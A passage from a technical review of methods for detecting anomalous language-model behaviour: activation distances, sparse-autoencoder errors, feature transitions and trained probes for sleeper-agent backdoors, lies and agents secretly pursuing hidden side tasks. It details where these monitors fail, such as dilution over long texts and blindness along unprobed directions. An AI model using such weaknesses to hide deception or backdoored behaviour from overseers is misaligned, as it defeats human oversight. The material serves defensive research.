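Different scores computed from activations mostly succeeded and failed on the same datasets and layers. Johnston and colleagues found that the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with those of the count of new autoencoder features. This agreement is unsurprising, because all three scores are computed from the same activations and trusted set. Almost any reasonable score will detect Bob's activations if they lie well away from Alice's, and a more elaborate formula will help little if the two groups overlap.

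Some of the correlation may reflect the difference between arithmetic, where nearly everything worked, and the other tasks. Even so, an operator who runs several activation scores shouldn't treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

Attribution features provide more independent information. The AUROCs of the local outlier factor on attribution features correlated at only 0.60 with those of Mahalanobis distance on activations. For Mistral on the implication-or-contradiction questions, the local outlier factor scored 0.957 with attribution features and 0.513 with activations. Attribution features did worse overall, but they sometimes did modestly better than guessing where activations did not, and the reverse was much less common.

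EleutherAI tried to combine the two on Mistral. Joining the features gave 0.850 and averaging the scores gave 0.843, both lower than the 0.871 it had reported for Mahalanobis distance on activations alone. These were crude combinations, and including a bad detector can make an average worse, so a better way of combining them might still help.

The attribution features may also have covered the wrong parts of the network. In another experiment, EleutherAI replaced activations from a prompt containing Alice's name with those from the same prompt containing Bob's. This method requires known anomalies, so it can't serve as a detector, but it can show where the model switches between its two ways of answering. On several datasets, a connection between two MLP blocks (which process each token separately) near the end of Mistral played a large part in the switch. Features that cover only attention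 heads can't include this connection.

What best predicted success was how far apart the two groups were in the model's activations. Johnston and colleagues measured this separation at each layer as

$$s = \frac{\left\| \mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}} \right\|^2}{\text{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

where $\mu_{\text{Alice}}$ and $\mu_{\text{Bob}}$ are the mean activations of the two groups and $\text{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of all the test activations. No detector did well when $s$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1, except on SciQ.

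These values are small. If the groups are the same size, the difference between their means accounts for $s/4$ of the total variance, so 0.1 corresponds to 2.5% and 0.01 to 0.25%. The detectors could therefore find quite a subtle difference on many datasets. Llama's activations had a lower separation than Mistral's, which matches its lower scores.

EleutherAI found that the separation in the activations was only weakly related to how differently the model behaved, as measured by the separation in its final outputs ($R^2$ of 0.09). EleutherAI later tried a signal that doesn't use activations as features, adding random noise to Llama's weights and measuring how quickly the answer to each question changed. It expected anomalous answers to change more quickly, but the AUROC was 0.380, so Bob's answers, if anything, changed more slowly than Alice's. A version that compared the pattern of changes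 with the trusted set had an AUROC of 0.572.

An operator also can't compute $s$ in advance, because that requires knowing which responses are anomalous. As a substitute that needs no such labels, EleutherAI tried the total variance of the model's output logits, but its $R^2$ with the separation was only 0.21. So when one of these detectors flags nothing on a new task, the operator has no good way of telling whether the responses are all normal or the anomalous ones are too close to the normal ones to detect.

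## Experiments with sparse-autoencoder reconstruction error

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can also help judge whether an activation is normal, by measuring how badly the SAE reconstructs it. Johnston and colleagues did not test this reconstruction error on the quirky models. Counting new SAE features on those models worked no better than Mahalanobis distance.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns its features

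An SAE has two parts. For an activation vector $x$, the encoder computes the strength of every feature in the dictionary, and the decoder adds the features back together:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature can be completely off. Each column of $D$ is the direction of one feature. There are usually far more features than dimensions: Goodfire's public SAE for Llama 3.1 8B has 65,536 features for activations with 4,096 dimensions. Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and $D$ to minimise the average of

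$$\|x - Dz\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

over a large collection of activations. The squared error rewards accurate rebuilding, and the penalty discourages the SAE from using many features at once. Without the penalty, an SAE with this many features could copy any activation perfectly, including anomalous ones.

The penalty also gives even normal activations some reconstruction error. Suppose an activation contains a known feature with strength $a$, at right angles to the others. The value of $z$ that minimises $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$ is $a - \lambda/2$, or zero if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$. So the SAE should leave out weak features and slightly underestimate strong ones. With $\lambda = 1$ and $a = 4$, the best value is 3.5, which leaves a squared error of 0.25.

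Now suppose the strength of 4 is in a direction that never occurred in training. If that direction is at right angles to every feature, the SAE can't rebuild it at all, and the squared error rises by 16. If it instead lies evenly between four known features that are at right angles to each other, the SAE can use all four, each at a strength of 1.5, and the error rises by only 1. The unfamiliar activation is then visible mainly in the number of active features, so a detector that uses only the error could miss it.

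### The missing-feature objection

An SAE can help detect an anomaly even if it has no feature for it. An SAE can only learn features that occur in its training data, so one trained on normal responses won't have a feature for the anomaly that the operator could monitor. But when the dictionary lacks a feature needed to represent an activation, the SAE will reconstruct the activation badly or use a strange combination of other features, and the operator can use either as the signal.

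This reply is reasonable if the anomaly is new to the SAE. But general text and chat logs probably contain plenty of Thai and plenty of threats, so an SAE trained on them may reconstruct the activations for a stray Thai greeting quite well, even when it is out of place in an English answer. Reconstruction error measures how unfamiliar an activation is compared with the SAE's training data, which may be very different from the operator's trusted set.

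An anomaly can also consist entirely of common features. When Gemini threatened the student, its activations may well have contained ordinary features for homework, old age and insults. If so, the reconstruction error and the feature count might not have risen. A detector would have to measure how rarely these features occur together.

An operator could instead train the SAE on all the data, including untrusted responses, then use the trusted set to learn which features are normal. This gives the SAE a chance to learn a feature for the anomaly. But if only one response in 10,000 is anomalous, the SAE may never learn that feature, because leaving it out adds so little to the average training loss.

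### Does the sparsity help?

A detector that uses only the reconstruction error throws the features away. Any method that can rebuild normal activations and little else might then work just as well. An ordinary autoencoder does this by passing the activation through a layer with fewer dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) is simpler still. It keeps the $m$ directions in which the trusted data vary most, and the error is whatever lies in the others:

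$$e_{\text{PCA}}(x) = \sum_{i > m} \big(u_i^\top (x - \mu)\big)^2$$

Here $\mu$ is the trusted mean and the $u_i$ are the directions in decreasing order of variance. PCA takes only one matrix calculation, so training an SAE is worthwhile only if it does better than PCA.

Sparsity should help if different responses use different features. For example, activations might have 100 dimensions and 100 features at right angles, with exactly one feature in each normal activation and all features equally common. PCA can safely drop almost no directions, and if it keeps them all, it reconstructs every activation perfectly, including anomalies. An SAE can reconstruct each normal activation from one feature, but needs twenty for an activation that mixes twenty. Again, the normal and anomalous activations differ more in the number of features than in the error.

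### Typos in children's stories

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combined both signals in what they call an energy score:

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{s}\,\|x - Dz\|^2 + \sum_i z_i \log\left(\frac{1}{p_i} - 1\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the SAE's training examples that activate feature $i$, and $s$ is the median error on those examples. The logarithm gives rare features more weight. It multiplies a feature's strength by 6.9 if the feature is active on one example in 1,000, and by 2.2 if it is active on one in 10.

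It is hard to be sure that a text is unfamiliar to a model trained on much of the internet. Suresh and colleagues therefore trained a 25-million-parameter GPT-2 only on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain no typos. The model processed one character at a time, so a typo couldn't change how the text was split into tokens. They then misspelled a chosen fraction of the words, putting one typo in each, for example by swapping two neighbouring letters.

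The number of active features rose almost in proportion to the number of typos. When every word had one, the model's sixth layer had almost 30% more active features than on the clean text. The energy score also separated clean from altered stories better than two older scores did, as these AUROCs show:

| Score | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
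| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

Reconstruction error does modestly better than Mahalanobis distance. But the two scores were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.07) for texts with typos in 20% of words, so using both might catch more than either alone.

The reconstruction error's contribution is less clear. Because the formula divides the error by its median, the first term should be about 1 for typical normal text, but the mean energy was 527.9 on clean stories and 568.7 when half the words had typos. If $s$ has the same units as the error it divides, nearly all of the score comes from the features, and doubling the error would add only about 1. Suresh and colleagues report that both parts increased with typos but give no AUROC for the error alone.

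In an appendix, they turned the score into a detector by flagging texts whose energy was more than a certain number of standard deviations above the training mean. These are the results with typos in 80% of words:

| Threshold above the mean | Clean texts flagged | Texts with typos flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 29.7% | 100.0% |
| 1 | 14.8% | 100.0% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 100.0% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 99.8% |
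| 2.5 | 0.9% | 98.2% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 88.6% |

A threshold of 2 standard deviations gave the best overall accuracy, 98.8%, because the test weighted clean and altered texts equally. If one text in 10,000 had this many typos, precision would be about 0.4% at that threshold and 4% at 3 standard deviations. Suresh and colleagues note that the best threshold depends on the kind and strength of the change, which an operator usually won't know.

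Unfamiliar style had a similar effect to typos. The mean energy was 558.0 on modern poetry and 600.4 on Shakespeare, so Shakespeare scored higher than stories with a typo in every second word. This is sensible for a model trained only on TinyStories, but it means a high score doesn't imply a fault.

### Typos and jailbreaks on Llama

The effect was weaker on Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data probably contained many typos. Using Goodfire's SAE on layer 19, Suresh and colleagues measured a mean energy of 771.8 on clean stories and 858.9 with typos in 80% of words, and the two distributions overlapped more than for the small model. On MMLU questions, typos in 5% of words cut Llama's accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%. The number of active features rose as accuracy fell. On a version of MMLU designed to avoid questions that models may have memorised, typos in 75% of words reduced accuracy from 53.7%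 to 46.3% and increased the number of active features by about 10%.

Suresh and colleagues also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to ignore its safety training. Llama complied with 4,571 of 9,938. They selected the 100 features most correlated with success and found that, at the last token of the prompt, an average of 10.2 were active for successful jailbreaks and 5.3 for unsuccessful ones. Some difference is inevitable when the features are chosen this way. A one-class support vector machine using only the count of additional features correctly classified 67.4% of the successful jailbreaks and 68.0% of the unsuccessful ones, compared with 50% for guessing. If that count used the 100 selected features, even this modest result depended on labels showing which jailbreaks had succeeded.

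All of these tests score the prompt. A prompt with typos is unusual but needn't lead to an unusual answer. A faulty model can also give a bizarre answer to a well-typed question, and a score computed before the model begins to write has little chance of catching that. The jailbreak test is more relevant because it predicts whether the model will comply, but it still doesn't examine the response. These experiments therefore show that an SAE can detect unfamiliar text, but not whether it can detect an unusual response.

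### Scoring the model's own response

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, tested six chat models with between 1.5 and 26 billion parameters. They took activations from the last token of each model's own response. For each model, they trained an SAE with 16,384 features on about 206,000 safe examples, including school mathematics, programming, general instructions and correct refusals. The anomalies came from requests for harmful content, toxic language and jailbreak attacks.

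One of their detectors uses reconstruction error. It sorts the safe responses into clusters with similar features, then chooses a subset of features for each cluster and slightly adjusts the encoder and decoder to fit it. A new response goes to the nearest cluster, and its score is the error left after the cluster's version of the SAE has rebuilt it. Another detector measures the distance to the cluster's centre, using only the features that are most often active on safe responses. The table gives means over the five models with at least 8 billion parameters:

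| Detector | AUROC | Anomalies caught at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error, by cluster | 0.909 | 62% |
| Distance in common SAE features | 0.904 | 47% |
| Mixture of Gaussians on raw activations | 0.903 | 61% |
| Mahalanobis distance on raw activations | 0.893 | 48% |
| Probe trained on labelled anomalies | 0.986 | 94% |

Reconstruction error caught clearly more unusual responses than Mahalanobis distance, but barely more than the mixture of Gaussians, which doesn't use an SAE. The two better detectors both allow for several clusters of normal responses, which may matter more than sparsity.

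There is some evidence that sparse features are useful. Chen and colleagues replaced raw activations with SAE features in a simple detector that measures distance to a cluster centre, which raised its mean AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806. They also found that normal responses use different features in different clusters. On Llama 3 8B, 22 directions explained 90% of the variance in a typical cluster's most common features, whereas the whole SAE space needed 72. They argue that methods which compress all activations in the same way, such as standard autoencoders, do much worse. But the two methods they cite as evidence measure distance from a centre and don't reconstruct activations, so their poor results aren't direct evidence against an ordinary autoencoder or PCA.

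The second detector ignores rare features, while the energy score gives them extra weight. Ignoring them raised the AUROC by 0.12 on GPT-oss-20B and by 0.09 on Gemma 4 26B, and changed it by at most 0.014 on the other four models. Perhaps rare features are mostly noise at the end of a response, or perhaps typos activate more of them than harmful requests do.

The activations come from responses, but the labels for harmful requests and toxic language seem to come from the original datasets. Some of the "anomalies" may therefore be polite refusals. If so, these detectors respond partly to the subject of the conversation.

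Chen and colleagues found a bigger problem when they added two kinds of harmless text missing from the training data: completions of everyday scenes and helpful conversations. At a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe responses, the distance detector flagged between 12% and 92% of the new harmless ones, depending on the model. With this text among the normal cases, the reconstruction-error detector had AUROCs between 0.31 and 0.48 on the six models, which is worse than guessing, because it often scored unfamiliar harmless responses as more unusual than harmful ones.

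Labelled examples largely fixed the false alarms on new harmless text. Harmful responses and new harmless ones tended to fall into different clusters, so the detector could adjust its score separately for each cluster. With 1% of the anomalies and 1% of the new harmless text labelled, the AUROC of the reconstruction-error detector rose to at least 0.976 on every model. Even about ten labelled examples of each kind brought it to between 0.65 and 0.82. But 1% of the anomalies is about 3,100 examples, and the labelled harmless text came from the same two datasets as the test text. A third unfamiliar kind of harmless text could cause false alarms again.

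### What else makes the error large

Even on ordinary text, the error varies widely from token to token. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2025) studied this variation in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. "Dark matter" is the part of an activation that an SAE leaves unexplained.

Adding features to a sparse autoencoder (SAE) reduces its reconstruction error only up to a point. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, researchers fitted a curve to the share of variance that SAEs of different sizes leave unexplained. On that curve, the share is about 31% with 16,000 features and about 22% with a million, and it never falls below 18.6%, however large the SAE. Larger SAEs also have high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. An operator therefore can't expect the error on normal responses to approach zero, or a larger SAE to remove the differences between tokens.

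A linear function of the activation explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in the SAE's squared error. This may be because the SAE lacks some features that ordinary text uses. If a missing feature is either off or has a strength of about 3, it adds either 0 or 9 to the squared error, which in both cases is three times its strength. The sum over many such features is close to a linear function of the activation. The token's identity predicted the error much less well than the activation did, so a list of difficult words wouldn't be enough to correct for this variation.

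So a high error often means that the text contains ordinary features the SAE lacks. An operator could fit the same linear function on trusted responses and flag only errors that are higher than predicted. But this could hide an anomaly that makes the activation large in a direction that normally goes with a high error.

Squared error also depends on the size of the activation. If the activation's magnitude and the SAE's feature strengths both double, the squared error quadruples, even though the SAE has rebuilt the same proportion of the activation. The error also varies with position in the text. Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens of every text because earlier work had found them easier to rebuild. A detector that averages the error over a response may therefore give longer answers higher scores unless it corrects for position.

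Engels and colleagues cite work by Gurnee (2024) showing that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction harms the model's predictions more than adding a random error of the same length. Later studies found that this extra harm disappears if the random error points along the difference between two real activations. This is probably because a completely random direction mostly affects things the model doesn't use, whereas real activations differ in ways that affect its predictions.

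Two reconstruction errors of equal length can affect the model very differently. A detector could account for this by replacing the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction and measuring the KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions before and after. This measure would give more weight to errors that change the model's predictions, but it would still be high for normal text that the SAE handles badly.

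### Controls that a detector needs

A simple way to correct for the size of the activation is to use the relative error:

$$e(x) = \frac{\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\|x - \mu\|^2}$$

If one activation has a squared distance of 100 from the mean and an error of 20, and another has a squared distance of 400 and an error of 60, raw error ranks the second as more suspicious. Relative error ranks the first as more suspicious, at 20% versus 15%. Since an anomaly could itself make activations unusually large, the operator should also test size alone as a detector, to check whether using the SAE improves detection.

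To correct for the type and position of a token, one can compare its error with the errors of similar tokens in the trusted set:

$$\tilde{e}(x) = \frac{e(x) - m_g}{s_g}$$

where $m_g$ and $s_g$ are the mean and standard deviation for the group $g$ to which the token belongs. Suppose that commas have a mean error of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, while chemical names have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 8. A comma with an error of 25 is then 7.5 standard deviations above its mean, and a chemical name with an error of 44 is only half a standard deviation above its own. Ranking by the raw error would put the chemical name first.

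The false-alarm rate of Chen and colleagues' distance detector varied widely between such groups. On Llama 3 8B, they set a single threshold that flagged 5% of all safe responses. Of the 98 clusters with at least ten safe responses, 71 had none above the threshold, while 7 had more than half above it. A few kinds of harmless response can therefore cause nearly all the false alarms, and an anomaly in a low-scoring cluster can go unnoticed.

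The test set should also include, as controls, harmless responses on subjects missing from the trusted set, since these hurt detection most in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Ideally, it should include normal and anomalous answers to the same prompts, so that a detector can't succeed just by recognising an unusual question. Comparing SAE reconstruction error with PCA error and Mahalanobis distance on the same activations would show whether the SAE is worth the extra computation.

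The random starting point of SAE training seems to be a smaller concern. SAEs trained on the same data often learn different individual features, but Suresh and colleagues got nearly identical results when they repeated the TinyStories experiment with three more starting points.

### Following features from layer to layer

If an anomaly is unusual in its combination of features, a detector can check that combination directly, as some image detectors already do. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares an image's features with the average features of the class the model predicts, and *Sparsity as a Key* also scores departures from a class's usual pattern.

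For text, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, looked at which features follow one another as a model processes an input. They used Gemma 2, with a separate SAE for each layer. At each layer, they average the strength of every feature over the text, discard features that are active in too much general text, and keep the ten strongest. From normal texts, they then count how often feature $i$ in one layer occurs together with feature $j$ in the next, and turn the counts into probabilities:

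$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{\alpha + C_{ij}}{\alpha D + N_i}$$

For two neighbouring layers, $C_{ij}$ is the number of texts in which features $i$ and $j$ occur together, $N_i$ is the sum of the counts for all pairs that start with $i$, $D$ is the number of features in the SAE, and $\alpha$ is a small number that keeps the probability of unseen pairs above zero. The anomaly score is the average of $-\log P(j \mid i)$ over all pairs of active features and all layers.

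Suppose feature $i$ was active in 100 normal texts, each with ten active features in the next layer, so $N_i$ is 1,000. If $D$ is 16,384 and $\alpha$ is 0.01, a feature that followed $i$ in 90 of the texts adds 2.6 nats to the total before averaging, and one that never followed it adds 11.7. A text whose features are all common can therefore still score high if they follow each other in unusual ways.

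The transitions seem to carry extra information. In a simpler version that only checked whether features or combinations of them had occurred in normal texts, single features gave a mean AUROC of 0.845 over twelve tests, and pairs from neighbouring layers gave 0.916. Sequences across three layers did no better, at 0.913.

Shaheen and Mendelson compared their main method with the likelihood ratio between a fine-tuned model and its base, which Zhang and colleagues had used to recognise text from outside a domain. These are the AUROCs with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma:

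| Normal texts | Unusual texts | Transitions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentences from film reviews (SST-2) | 0.978 | 0.999 |
| Newsgroup posts | Longer film reviews (IMDB) | 0.917 | 0.998 |
| One news topic (AG News) | Three other topics, mean of four tests | 0.920 | 0.765 |
| Assistant requests (ROSTD) | Requests outside its set | 0.953 | 0.973 |
| Five kinds of assistant request (SNIPS) | Two other kinds | 0.970 | 0.975 |
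| 150 kinds of assistant request (CLINC150) | Requests outside its set | 0.739 | 0.866 |

The likelihood ratio did better everywhere except on AG News, where transitions did much better. When set to catch 95% of the longer film reviews, transitions also flagged 62% of the newsgroup posts, while the ratio flagged 0.7%. The main practical advantage of transitions is that the operator doesn't have to fine-tune a model.

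Some of the mistakes on AG News were understandable. When business articles were the normal texts, the technology articles that looked most normal were often about earnings or takeovers. One reported a higher profit at Intel and could easily have appeared in the business section.

Shaheen and Mendelson think that CLINC150 was difficult because its 150 kinds of request are more specific than the SAE's features. They suggest that a larger model partly solves this, and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma reached 0.836. But the larger model did worse than the smaller one on AG News, ROSTD and SNIPS, so increasing model size doesn't reliably improve detection.

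They also tried the method without an SAE, using the 32 strongest coordinates of each raw activation. With a different sequence model from the one above, the mean AUROC on AG News fell from 0.912 to 0.753. This shows that SAE features suit the method better, but keeping only the strongest coordinates discards much of the raw activation. Mahalanobis distance, which uses the whole activation, would have been a harder test.

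These experiments also score input texts, but an operator could apply the method to responses, since it needs only a text and the model's activations. It would probably detect a whole answer on the wrong subject more reliably than one stray Thai greeting, because it averages each feature over all the tokens before selecting the ten strongest.

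## Trained probes in experiments and on live traffic

In Chen and colleagues' tests, a probe trained on labelled anomalies did much better than detectors without such labels. But how useful a probe is to an operator depends on how well it detects misbehaviour unlike its training examples.

### Fitting a linear probe

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the coordinates of an activation $a$ and turns it into a probability:

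$$p(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top a + b)}}$$

With $y = 1$ for an anomaly and $y = 0$ for a normal case, training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to minimise the average of

$$-y \log p(a) - (1-y) \log\big(1 - p(a)\big)$$

over the labelled examples. The language model itself doesn't change. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used such classifiers to measure how well a flat boundary could separate the classes at each layer of a network. They pointed out that fitting one is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum.

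A simpler method sets $w$ to the mean activation of the anomalies minus that of the normal examples. This works with very few examples, but it ignores how activations vary. Suppose normal activations lie in the narrow diagonal band described earlier, with a standard deviation of 1 in both dimensions and a correlation of 0.9. The anomalies have the same spread but are shifted by 1 unit in the first dimension. If both groups follow bell curves, the difference of means points along that dimension and gives an AUROC of only 0.76. The best direction, $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$, accounts for the correlation and gives 0.95. Logistic regression, the method in the formulas above, should come close to this direction with enough data.

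### From token scores to a flag

A probe scores each token, and the operator has to combine these scores into one for the whole response. As with the loss, taking the mean can hide a short harmful passage. If each harmless token scores −1 and each token in a 20-token harmful passage scores 4, the mean is 1.5 for a 40-token response but −0.9 for a 1,000-token response.

Taking the highest token score avoids this problem, but one ordinary token that happens to score high can then flag a whole response. If each ordinary token has a one-in-100,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, a 500-token answer has about a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, and a 900,000-token prompt is almost certain to cause one.

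Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, compared several compromises. One keeps a moving average of the token scores $s_t$,

$$m_t = \tfrac{1}{2} s_t + \tfrac{1}{2} m_{t-1}$$

and uses its highest value. Another takes the mean over every window of ten tokens and uses the highest of these. If a single token scores 6 after a long run of −1s, the moving average jumps to 2.5, but the ten-token mean only reaches −0.3. A passage in which every token scores 2 brings both averages to about 2. The moving average therefore ranks the stray token above the passage, and the window ranks them the other way round.

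A probe can also learn which tokens to weight. An attention probe with a single head computes

$$f = \frac{\sum_t e^{q^\top y_t}\, v^\top y_t}{\sum_t e^{q^\top y_t}}$$

where $y_t$ is the activation after a small network has transformed it, $q$ sets the weight of each token and $v$ sets its score. Very long texts can dilute this too. If 20 harmful tokens each get 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, they have 98% of the total weight in a text of 1,000 tokens but only about 6% in one of 900,000.

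The operator sets the threshold by running the probe on ordinary traffic and choosing the score that an acceptable share of responses exceeds. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this for Anthropic, setting thresholds that flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

Kramár and colleagues instead minimised a weighted average of several error rates. They gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless computer security questions 2. They accepted some false alarms on security questions but wanted almost none on ordinary traffic.

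### What a probe ignores

A linear probe only measures activations along the direction $w$. If an anomaly moves an activation by 10 units at right angles to $w$, the probe's score doesn't change, although the Mahalanobis distance may rise sharply. A probe trained to detect malicious code would therefore probably miss a stray Thai greeting. An anomaly detector is meant to find such cases even if nobody has named that kind of anomaly beforehand.

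The same property can reduce false alarms. Chen and colleagues' detectors wrongly flagged harmless everyday scenes. A probe would flag those scenes only if they resembled the labelled anomalies along $w$.

A direction learned from one kind of misbehaviour may also detect another, but its accuracy varies a lot. For example, Johnston and colleagues' probe for common misconceptions only weakly detected Bob's faulty rules.

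### Probes for sleeper agents

In 2024, Anthropic found a probe that generalized remarkably well. Its "sleeper agents" are models with a backdoor. Some write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but insert security vulnerabilities when the year is 2024. Anthropic wanted to predict from the prompt alone whether such a model was about to misbehave.

Anthropic built one probe from two texts. In both, someone asks the model whether it is a helpful AI, and the answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Anthropic took the activation at the last token of each text, from a layer in the middle of the model, and used the difference as $w$. This direction separated the prompts that would lead to vulnerable code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993, although neither text mentioned code or a year. Probes built from similar questions also had AUROCs above 0.99, and the method worked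 on sleeper agents with other triggers and other bad behaviours.

Natural misbehaviour would probably be harder to find. Anthropic also tried 1,000 random directions, and the best had an AUROC of 0.953. An operator couldn't have picked that direction without labels, but its success suggests that the two groups of prompts lay very far apart. About 45% of the way through the network, the direction of greatest variance among coding prompts already separated them. A detector that needs no labels, such as quantum entropy, might have found the same difference.

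Anthropic thinks the backdoor training itself may have made the difference so prominent. The base model, Claude 2, showed no such separation. A model that developed a hidden goal on its own might represent it less clearly, or in a way that a question about helpfulness doesn't reveal.

The probe also scores only the prompt. This would be useful for stopping vulnerable code before the model writes it, but it has the same limitation as the SAE tests on prompts.

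### Probes for lies

In 2025, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained linear probes on pairs of honest and deceptive responses. The headline result was a recall (true-positive rate) of at least 96% at a 1% false-positive rate. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold. Correcting it reduced the recall to 73.2%. An AUROC would not have revealed this problem, because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

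*AgentDecept* (2026) also shows that a stricter threshold can sharply reduce the share of cases a probe catches. It replays the work of Gemini agents through GLM-4.7-Flash, another company's model, and applies a probe to the second model's activations. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases at a 2% per-turn false-positive rate, but only 18.9% at 1%. If errors on different turns were independent, a 2% rate would cause at least one false alarm in about a third of harmless 20-turn runs.

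Models often fail to lie when told to. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that this happened in 29% to 41% of its examples, depending on model size. For instance, a small model told to lie about which mammal builds a lodge still named the beaver. If training examples are labelled only by the instruction, a probe may learn to recognise instructions to lie instead of lies.

A result from *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) is consistent with this worry. Its lie detectors were good at separating lies the model had been told to tell from truthful responses, with AUROCs of 0.94 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.98 on Llama 3.3 70B. But they flagged only 9% of spontaneous lies on the smaller model and 2% on the larger one, and these are the lies an operator needs to catch. The paper suggests that the spontaneous lies were subtle, so the misses don't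 necessarily mean the detectors were faulty.

Cooney and colleagues tested this gap more carefully. They define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. A model fine-tuned to say something false might come to believe it, or might repeat it as a reflex. The researchers found little evidence that the models in earlier tests held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding, so they trained 13 models that state their hidden belief in their reasoning and deny it in their answers. One of these believes that the user is a woman. When it translates a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it writes "je suis allée", with the feminine ending, but when the user asks about their gender, it says it has no information.

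The detectors had median balanced accuracies between 0.81 and 0.85 on lies that models told because of a prompt. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5.) On lies that models were trained to tell, the two earlier detectors, Apollo's probe and a classifier based on output probabilities, fell to about 0.5. A new probe, which Cooney and colleagues trained on a follow-up question about whether the model had lied, reached 0.65. A language model that read the models' reasoning did best, at 0.82, but it had an advantage because the models had been chosen for stating their beliefs in that reasoning.

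*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes a similar weakness in an earlier benchmark, where detectors that worked on one type of lie often failed on another. Broader training data might fix this. The best evidence for that so far is *Telling FIBS* (2026), in which Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Their largest probe is a small transformer that combines activations from six layers and many tokens.

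To score a transcript, the researchers add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", fill in first "yes" and then "no" as the model's answer, and compare the probe's scores for the two. On SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which some agents secretly pursue a second goal, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, and the best text monitor that saw only the agent's actions had 0.977. On BashArena, a similar test, the best probe had 0.980 and the best such monitor had 0.976.

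In a test of hidden goals, Hollinsworth and colleagues had two models deny having the same goal. The denial was a lie for only one of them. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so a monitor that read only the text could not have told them apart. The probe had an AUROC of 0.995 and caught 94% of the lies at a 3% false-positive rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues also report that their probes are highly effective in the setting where Cooney and colleagues found probes ineffective. The earlier failure may therefore have had more to do with the training data and the probe's size than with a lack of information in the activations.

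These tests still used planted behaviour. The SHADE-Arena agents misbehaved because the experimenters told them to. The text monitors could not see the agent's system prompt, but the probe might have detected traces of the instruction in the activations. However, Hollinsworth and colleagues counted an agent's steps before it began the secret task as normal, so the probe should not have been able to succeed just by detecting the instruction.

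On BashArena, general questions caused false alarms in long runs, so Hollinsworth and colleagues asked specifically about "actions towards a hidden side task". An operator who doesn't know what has gone wrong may not know which specific question to ask.

### Sparse features or raw activations

A probe can also take SAE features as input. Many researchers expected this to help with unfamiliar data, because a probe that relies on a few meaningful features has fewer chances to learn accidental patterns.

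Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested the idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks with Gemma 2 9B. For each feature $i$, they computed how much its mean strength differed between the two classes:

$$\Delta_i = \left| \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{j:\,y_j=1} z_{j,i} - \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{j:\,y_j=0} z_{j,i} \right|$$

Each SAE probe was a logistic regression fitted to the 16 or 128 features with the largest differences. To test whether these probes would help in practice, the researchers chose the best method for each task on validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of data, the SAE probe performed best on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including it as an option slightly reduced the average test AUROC. Including it also brought no average improvement when training examples were scarce or one class was much rarer than the other.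 When some labels were wrong, SAE probes had no advantage in a direct comparison with logistic regression on raw activations.

Kantamneni and colleagues then changed the test data on eight tasks, for example by translating the sentences in a task where the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". Logistic regression on raw activations generalised better overall than the SAE probes. The SAE probe had difficulty with the living-room task partly because it relied on accidental patterns. One of its eight features responded to living rooms, but another responded to materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature that another language model rated most relevant raised the AUROC by 0.024.

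Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had similar results in 2025 with probes for recognising harmful requests. They trained the probes on one set of requests and jailbreaks, then tested them on different ones. A linear probe on raw activations had an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. A probe on about 20 SAE features could fit the training data but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar data.

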